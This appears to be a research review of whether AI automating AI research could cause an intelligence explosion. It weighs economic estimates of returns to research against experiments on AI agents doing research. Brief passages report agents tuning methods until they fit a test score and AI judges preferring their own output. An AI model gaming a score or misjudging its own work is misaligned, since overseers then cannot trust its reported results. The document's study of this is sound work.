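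These ideas are sensible, but they may help only once. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many, and research gets faster. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this leaves the condition for acceleration unchanged. To escape the bottleneck permanently, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Data from four AI companies point to substitutes in one version and complements in the other, so they do not settle which version is right.

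### Tasks that people still do

Jones's equation adds up research effort as though all researchers were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

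Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. If AI writes better code with the same computing power, most people would call it more capable, but Tadepalli counts this as efficiency because AI could already write code.

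If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit how fast research can go. As in Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks, if research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, automating nine-tenths of them makes it at most ten times as fast. The limit is higher if extra automated work can partly make up for scarce human work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research can become at most a hundred times as fast.

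If capability alone improves, AI learns to do more tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips across all of them. Eventually AI contributes so little to each task that giving some of them back to people would work just as well, and automating more tasks brings no further gain.

Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate *r* for each kind of progress, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates. The *r* for efficiency is much like the ordinary *r*. The *r* for capability is above 1 if the limit set by human tasks more than doubles each time cumulative research doubles. When research needs tasks in fixed proportions, the share of tasks only people can do must fall by more than half with each doubling.

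In this model, progress can accelerate without limit even though AI never takes over every task. This contradicts the common assumption that an intelligence explosion requires full automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. But Tadepalli assumes that AI keeps reducing the human share at the same pace relative to its own improvement. If the last few tasks, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, are much harder to automate than the rest, the human share could stop shrinking and progress would stall. The model also covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an acceleration that the model allows.

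### Data and training time

A bottleneck can slow down every step of a process while each step still takes less time than the last. Forethought relies on this distinction in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It argues that the amount of data is not a serious obstacle, because better software needs less data as well as less computing power to reach the same ability, and because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments.

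Data quality is a bigger problem. Companies now improve it partly by filtering what people have written and paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, which is harder. Today's models also understand current methods partly because people have written millions of tutorials and programs that use them, but nobody will have written any for a method that AI has just invented.

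Forethought expects these problems to make each step harder by roughly the same proportion. If every doubling takes 50 percent longer, the first three take 9, 6.4 and 4.5 months instead of 6, 4.2 and 3. The total for the whole series rises from 20.5 months to about 31, but the doublings still get shorter. This holds if the slowdown factor is constant, but if making good data became harder with every doubling, it could cancel the acceleration. In this example, the slowdown factor would have to grow by about 41 percent per doubling to do so.

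Forethought takes more seriously the problem that some new methods work well only in models trained with a lot of computing power and data. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, *r* would also be halved, for example from 2 to 1. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping until the company has enough computing power to use them. They also suggest, more hopefully, that researchers may have found so many methods suited to large models because they expected models to keep growing. In that case, researchers might find other methods if computing power stayed fixed.

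Training runs cause a further delay, because the company doesn't get the full benefit of a better training method until it has trained a new model. Forethought answers that the company can use part of each gain to shorten its runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could cut its runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. In one version of Forethought's model, training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which uses up one extra doubling of efficiency. When *r* is 2 and λ is 1, the pace doubles after every three doublings of efficiency instead of every two, and the infinite series lasts about 29 months instead of 20.5.

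The delay from retraining could be longer if early training runs are slow. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that retraining would make an explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if that run lasted 30 days. It describes these estimates as rough.

All of this assumes that training time can keep shrinking. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that if it cannot, extra staff and chips eventually stop making the feedback faster. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, an extra improvement can grow by at most half every six months, however large the research effort.

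### Spurts that stall

AI will probably help with some parts of AI development much more than with others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short burst of acceleration. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the computing power that process needs cuts the total from 100 units to 75. Further halvings cut the total to 62.5 and then about 56, but it can never fall below 50. AI may be improving that process faster and faster, but each halving reduces the total by less.

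A method can also reach its own limit. If the programs that carry out a model's calculations already use half of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double the speed. Other kinds of algorithm have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking results takes few resources, such as reducing the cost of running a trained model. They expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures, where testing an idea takes far more. If so, the first clear acceleration may come in the work that is easiest to automate, and a year of very fast progress there would be weak evidence that progress as a whole had become self-sustaining.

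### Three loops with different delays

If software improvements run out, AI could still improve its own hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops and roughly estimate how much each could increase AI's effective computing power before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Possible increase |
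|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new model | Ten trillion times |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | A further million times |
| Chip production | Uses robots to mine materials and to build and run factories | Years to build a new factory | A further 100,000 times, or far more with solar power collected in space |

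Estimates of possible increases involve a lot of guesswork, but the differences in delay have clear causes. A chip factory can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year.

They expect AI to take over the work in the same order. AI companies can record how their own researchers work and use the records as training data. Much of the knowledge about chip-making is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices, and testing it requires physical experiments. Chip production would also need capable robots, which have developed relatively slowly.

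The later loops could restart the earlier ones. A company that had nearly exhausted the possible software improvements for its existing chips would find more improvements when better chips arrived. So even if *r* for software is below 1, progress might still accelerate when software and chip technology improve together.

Chip production has an unusual advantage because its returns don't depend entirely on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is enough for steady exponential growth. If the robots also get better, growth speeds up, unless scarce raw materials cancel the gain. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 percent for software alone and 90 percent for all three loops together, leaving aside regulation and conflict. Software could move fastest, but it is the loop they are least sure could sustain itself. The three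 loops together would take longer because they require mines and factories.

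## Measured returns to AI research

The doubt about whether software progress alone could keep speeding up is mostly about the value of *r*, the returns to research. Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure because AI progress has no agreed unit, and the companies that do most of the research publish little about how many people and how much computing power they use for it.

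### Chips, chess and computer vision

Economists have made estimates of this kind for older industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that doubling the power of a chip took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

The 18-fold rise in research is consistent with returns high enough for self-sustaining progress. It amounts to a little over four doublings, while chip performance, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times in the same period, which makes *r* about 5. Forethought gives similar figures, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics processors that run AI, but adds that both may be somewhat too high. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but each doubling of research still produced several doublings of performance. Chip progress did not sustain itself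 because better chips did not produce more engineers.

Returns are far lower elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and his co-authors found a value of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and that Epoch's attempt to reproduce the result gave 0.25. At 0.25, research effort has to rise sixteenfold for each doubling of productivity. Returns vary so much between industries that other industries are a poor guide to AI, and the obvious next step is to look at software.

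The software with the best records is the chess program Stockfish. Its developers estimate how much each update raises its playing strength and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) converted the gains in strength into equivalent gains in computing time and used the number of tests to measure research effort. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 1.1. For four other kinds of software, they had only a single average rate of improvement and the number of people publishing papers.

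| Software | What became more efficient | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing time for a given playing strength | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints | Solving problems | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Computing power for training | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | Data for training | 1.6 |
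| Solvers that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | Solving problems | 3.5 |

Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess estimate because each of the others rests on a single data point, so nobody can check how well the model fits. But each chess test uses computing power, so the number of tests measures computing power as well as human thought. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure training efficiency, while the feedback loop depends on how efficiently a company can *run* its AI researchers. On this evidence, an *r* above 1 is quite plausible for software, and so is an *r* slightly below 1.

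### From computer vision to a forecast

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in the first of two Forethought papers from 2025, argue that *r* for AI software is probably above 1. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. This is roughly midway between the eight months it takes for the training efficiency of language models to double and the 3.6 months it takes for the price of running them to halve, although the price also fell because chips got cheaper and companies accepted lower profit margins. They also compare algorithms in general, which improved by a median of 28 percent a year, with the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, which grew by about 7 percent a year. That gives an *r* of 4, which they advise readers to treat with particular caution.

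Their best guess from this evidence is an *r* between 1 and 4. They then lower this range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of computing power and an AI company in a software-only explosion would not.

In a later Forethought paper, Davidson and Thomas Houlden set out the adjustments one at a time, so readers can see how much each one matters.

| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterwards |
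|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision, as above | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Further gains come after the main training run, from better tools and instructions, for example | 4 |
| Multiply by 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 0.56 | Researchers no longer get larger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
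| Subtract 0.5 | Returns worsen by 2030 as easy improvements run out | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on the two upward adjustments, without which *r* would be about 0.6 even before the last step. The doubling for capability is the larger adjustment and has weaker support. It depends on how many extra copies of an AI would be worth as much as one more capable AI. Davidson and Houlden chose a value between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity.

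They let *r* range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, and treat equal proportional steps within that range as equally likely. This puts about 60 percent of the probability above 1. Their estimate that progress will probably (about 60 percent) accelerate after AI takes over the research therefore follows directly from the range they chose.

To forecast the pace of progress, they also need to estimate how much AI would speed it up at the start. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much thinking, but they expect software progress to speed up only 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8, because the AI researchers would have to share the same computing power. They also guess that software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before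 reaching its limits. They then run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

These are years of total AI progress, including progress from more computing power. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years' worth in one year would require six years' worth of software improvements. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They also say it probably exaggerates the explosion, because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easier improvements before the full takeover. The ranges that produce the table are mostly their judgements, so it is best read as a careful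 statement of what they believe.

### What counts as research effort

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same statistical approach to language models in 2025. Their central estimate was 1.89, and Tadepalli gives their range as 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill do not take these figures at face value, though a range entirely above 1 would otherwise be strong support for an intelligence explosion.

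One reason is that they measured research effort by counting papers on language processing. Language models also use ideas from elsewhere, such as shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, which owe a lot to work on image recognition. A count of language papers leaves that work out, and it doesn't measure the computing power researchers used.

Another estimate uses the inputs of a single company, OpenAI. From late 2022, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, roughly its share of the research budget, total effort doubled about 1.7 times a year. Training efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. Dividing 1.6 by 1.7 gives an *r* just under 1. The estimate leaves out research at universities and other companies, whose ideas OpenAI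 also used. Their staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so including them would push *r* back up.

Ho and Whitfill's most damaging correction is that all these estimates come from a period when people and computing power grew together, whereas in a software-only explosion only the supply of AI researchers grows. In an intermediate case where labour and compute are partly interchangeable, only labour's share of research effort counts towards the feedback. That share is about a third, so *r* falls to a third of its measured value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and every one of their estimates drops below 1.

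Forethought corrects for the same problem but lowers its estimate by only a quarter. The two corrections differ because they attribute different shares of past progress to extra computing power. Davidson and Houlden argue that the most important experiments are about as large as a company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the supply of compute, so researchers could not run many more of these experiments, and the extra compute deserves less of the credit. Ho and Whitfill credit compute in proportion to its cost. Neither approach has much direct evidence.

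The growth equation itself is also a problem. Charles Jones wrote it for economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, but here it has to describe research effort that grows a thousandfold in a few years. With enough researchers, the equation predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, although experiments would still take time to finish. Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the existing data will not help much and would rather see experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

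### One set of company data, two answers

Whitfill and Wu used AI companies' purchases to try to measure how easily labour can replace compute in research. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. They reasoned that when wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace one with the other will buy more compute per employee.

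As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies increased compute per employee even faster than its relative price fell. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. At that elasticity, if the relative price of compute halved, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee.

The second version counts only experiments close in size to the company's largest model. The price of a single calculation fell, but the largest models grew so quickly that the price of one full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, so they probably couldn't easily do without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean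 that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers are based on the same purchases, but they differ because one version prices compute per calculation and the other per full-sized experiment.

Both results are also weaker than they look. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company and in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, and they admit that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. With a different method of calculating the price of compute, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line at 1. They describe this as qualitatively similar, which seems generous, since an explosion is far less plausible below that line.

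### Gains that depend on scale

An efficiency gain may also be worth less in a small model than in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular inventions, and extrapolated the differences to the size of the largest models. According to Tadepalli, the researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which about 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining gain, which does not depend on scale, is only about 2.6-fold (6,930 divided by 2,700), or 9 percent a year.

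The estimate of *r* depends heavily on model size. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency improved by about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. If research staff grew 2.4-fold a year, *r* is slightly above 1 for the largest models and about 0.5 for small ones. It is about 0.1 if we count only the 9 percent that is independent of scale. If new inventions continue to help mainly models larger than any that exist today, a company with a fixed supply of chips would run out of useful inventions quite soon.

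That conclusion is too gloomy if researchers favoured such methods only because they expected models to keep growing.

### How strong the loop is now

The estimates so far mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the feedback is today, when AI does some of it. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of them explain that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to grow faster than before. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

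- the return to research, or how much efficiency improves when research effort grows,
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and
- how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency improves.

One estimate of the return to AI research is 1, because research output and inputs have grown at the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have AI companies' staff and the supply of AI chips.

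They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmark scores so that models of different years can be compared. Among past models, 1 percent more training compute went with about 0.065 more ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 percent more efficiency has the same effect, and the way they define capability turns this into an elasticity of 6.5. (In more familiar terms, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.)

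The calculation still lacks a figure for how much each ECI point adds to research effort. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, that figure would have to exceed 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, just enough to produce the next doubling.

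Anthropic's models give a rough idea of how much each point adds to productivity. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that they get about four times as much done with Claude. If productivity quadrupled over 16 points, each point added about 9 percent, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The table gives the same calculation for other gains, including the 1.4- to 2-fold improvement that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

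| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% |
| 2-fold | 4% |
| 4-fold | 9% |
| 10-fold | 15% |

Even 9 percent is probably too high an average for this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. The figure also covers only human work, which is just part of research. If human work makes up a third of research, about the share of model development costs that goes to researchers' pay, quadrupling it would raise total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

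Another of their formulas supports the same conclusion. It multiplies the value of a more capable AI, relative to running more copies, by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Given the available estimates of that relative value, the product reaches 15 percent only if running AI takes up somewhere between half and all of the research budget. Companies do not publish this share, but it is probably still low.

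The threshold, however, is no more certain than the 9 percent figure. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when measured across the whole process of developing a model. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent. The reported fourfold gain would then be enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on using the older, narrower measure of efficiency.

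An average over 16 points can also be misleading if most of the gain came near the end. Suppose, as an invented example, that productivity rose only 1.5-fold over the first 10 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came in the last six. The average would still be 9 percent per point, but each of the last six points would have added nearly 18 percent, which is above the threshold. This pattern is plausible, since the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger, which seems a fair reading of very limited data.

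### Why the estimates disagree

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A gain of 9 percent per ECI point, against a threshold of 15 percent, means it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The two estimates are closer than they seem. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, Naam's range corresponds to a gain of 1.5 to 3 percent per ECI point, or a rise in total research effort of about 30 to 60 percent over the 16 points. Someone who believes the engineers' fourfold figure but thinks that human work is only a third of research would therefore reach the optimistic end of Naam's range. Naam gives weight to OpenAI's records, in which AI models still often need human help with short research tasks, but he allows that he may be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

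Tadepalli reaches a more favourable result because he uses his model to ask whether progress would eventually accelerate if AI kept taking over research tasks at the recent pace, not whether progress already sustains itself. For progress to accelerate, his values of *r* for efficiency and for capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) must both be above 1.

For efficiency, he divides the logarithm of yearly improvement (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of growth in research staff (about 2.4-fold). This gives an *r* of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

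Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, and arrives at an *r* of 3.45 for capability. This estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, and that METR's tasks are typical of AI research. In AI research, deciding what to work on may be hard even when it takes little time.

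Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the ranges in the literature, and progress accelerated in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it only reflects how widely published estimates vary. A more robust result, in his view, is that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 percent of the draws. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

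The simulation counts only staff as research effort. If effort had grown as fast as Ho and Whitfill's combined measure of OpenAI's staff and compute, the efficiency figure would be about 0.8 instead of 1.07, and far fewer draws would end in an intelligence explosion. Counting only staff explains much of the disagreement between Tadepalli and the sceptics.

The two sides still disagree despite newer evidence. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026) describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but does not rule it out, as the history of chips shows.

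In the same month, METR published a study of Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the recent gain per ECI point may be well above the average of the past two years. If the extra compute caused most of the acceleration, the faster progress is little evidence of how strong the self-improvement loop is.

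## Experiments on AI doing AI research

AI companies hire people and buy chips while they improve their models, so nobody can tell from their overall pace of progress how much the AI contributed. Experiments can separate these causes because the experimenter decides who gets which problem, how long they have and what help they may use. Most experiments so far are small, and they measure different skills.

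### Helping human programmers

In the best-known early experiment, run by METR in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved about 20 percent.

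Those tools date from early 2025, and the result no longer describes current AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial can no longer measure the gain reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. The remaining tasks were therefore ones where AI helped less, so the raw data probably understate the benefit. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task is a poor measure of how much they finish in a day.

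The old trial still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which is a reason to be careful with staff surveys at AI companies.

Automated checks can mislead too. On a common programming benchmark, an AI agent's fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes.

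### Problems with a score

AI has done best where a computer can score each attempt. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

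The improvement in eleven months is very large, and on this task the newer model clearly outperforms what a human expert can do in a day. But the ratio of 52 to 4 doesn't mean that AI now does research 13 times as well as a person. An expert with a month might get well beyond 4 times, and the possible gain depends on how wasteful the starting code was. A company that has already tuned its training code would gain much less from the same skill.

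Anthropic has also had a team of Claude agents research whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, a problem on which progress can be scored. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers a method recovers. If those performances are 60 and 80, a method that gets the strong model to 70 recovers half of the gap.

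Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

The two sides put in unequal effort, since two people working a forty-hour week would have spent about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. More seriously, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Hundreds of hours of trial and error to raise one score may produce a method that suits that particular test, and a person who understood why the method worked might have noticed this sooner.

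### Getting more from each experiment

Both of these tests mix skill at programming with skill at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tries to isolate the second skill, which AI researchers call *research taste*. It contains eight new problems in AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile instructions. The researcher, who may be a person or an AI model, only describes experiments in words. The same AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, runs every researcher's experiments on a single chip and reports a score before the researcher proposes the next idea. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of elapsed time.

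For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They paid each one to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the better attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed all 40 hours to reach a final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2.

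Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The result is strong evidence that AI can now beat good researchers at choosing the next experiment when it can see a score. The evidence is even stronger because the model's average attempt was compared with the best human one.

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. But their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months throughout. Newer models are mostly improving at reaching a good solution quickly, and are improving much more slowly at finding solutions nobody else finds.

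Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the AI researchers' submissions with the published literature. None contained an entirely new component. Most of the better ones combined known methods, and some of the later ones altered a known method. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined published methods and 8 percent changed one. The results therefore do not show that AI lacks originality, since problems that fit on one chip for 40 hours may not require inventions.

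The experts were better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

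### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents do research when nobody supplies a score. The team obtained the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's personality by adjusting the numbers inside it. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable because the data have changed.

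Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' version. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agents work on the same question as a real study but cannot see that study.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, one with a score of 2 out of 6 and the other with 1, although the agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and needed only minor technical help. Of the 11 collaborators who were asked beforehand and answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

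They went wrong after that. On the personality question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it ran small tests of six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and tried no others, although 110 hours remained. It then wrote a paper claiming that the model's inner workings offered no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "highly non-scientific", because a few failed attempts do not show that nothing would work.

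The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether these reviewers can tell the difference or would have rejected any paper.

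Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some leading members of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this. The team repeated one of the two projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same faults, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

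A more important gap is that no human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days; the original authors had months. The agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but a person new to the problem might also have fallen short in a week. Kirgis and colleagues can fairly reply that the worst faults were poor choices of data and bad reasoning, and that the agents stopped with time and money left.

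Epoch AI found similar faults when it tested models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, which Epoch graded by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026, the best two models averaged 65 percent (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

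On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable 5.2, though the two are nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in this kind of work. But some of Epoch's tasks have little to do with building AI, so the test is better evidence about broad capabilities than about AI research.

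### Judging what is worth doing

The shadow evaluations involve dozens of decisions over several days, so they can't show which kind of judgement failed. Anthropic has tried to test single decisions by searching records of its researchers' work with Claude for moments when a researcher took a wrong turn. It found 129, showed AI models the work up to each one, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher made the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

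Anthropic chose only moments when the human choice could be improved, so a score above 50 percent does not mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A weak chess player might also beat a grandmaster's move quite often if the test used only positions where the grandmaster had blundered. The comparison between models is more informative because they were all tested on the same moments. The newer model won about 17 more of the 129, which suggests real progress. But this comparison also relies on an AI judge, which is a concern because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

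In another test, Anthropic asked AI safety researchers which of two research proposals they preferred, then tested whether AI models could identify their choice. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Experienced researchers would agree on an estimated 77 percent.

That figure was reached only after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and Anthropic had removed the less confident judgements. Before that, agreement between researchers was only 53 percent. So researchers agree little about which projects are promising, which makes this skill hard to measure and probably hard to teach to a machine. The test also measures agreement with experts' preferences, so a model that disagreed with the experts and turned out to be right would lose marks.

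### Why quick checks matter so much

With a reliable score, AI can make up for a lack of insight by trying many times. Suppose each attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing an improvement. A hundred attempts then have an 87 percent chance of producing at least one, and the score shows which attempts worked. Without a score, the AI must judge for itself which of the hundred results are worth keeping, and agents lacked that judgement in the shadow evaluations.

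AI companies can also train a model directly on problems where a computer can check the answer. But it may take months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and experts may disagree even then.

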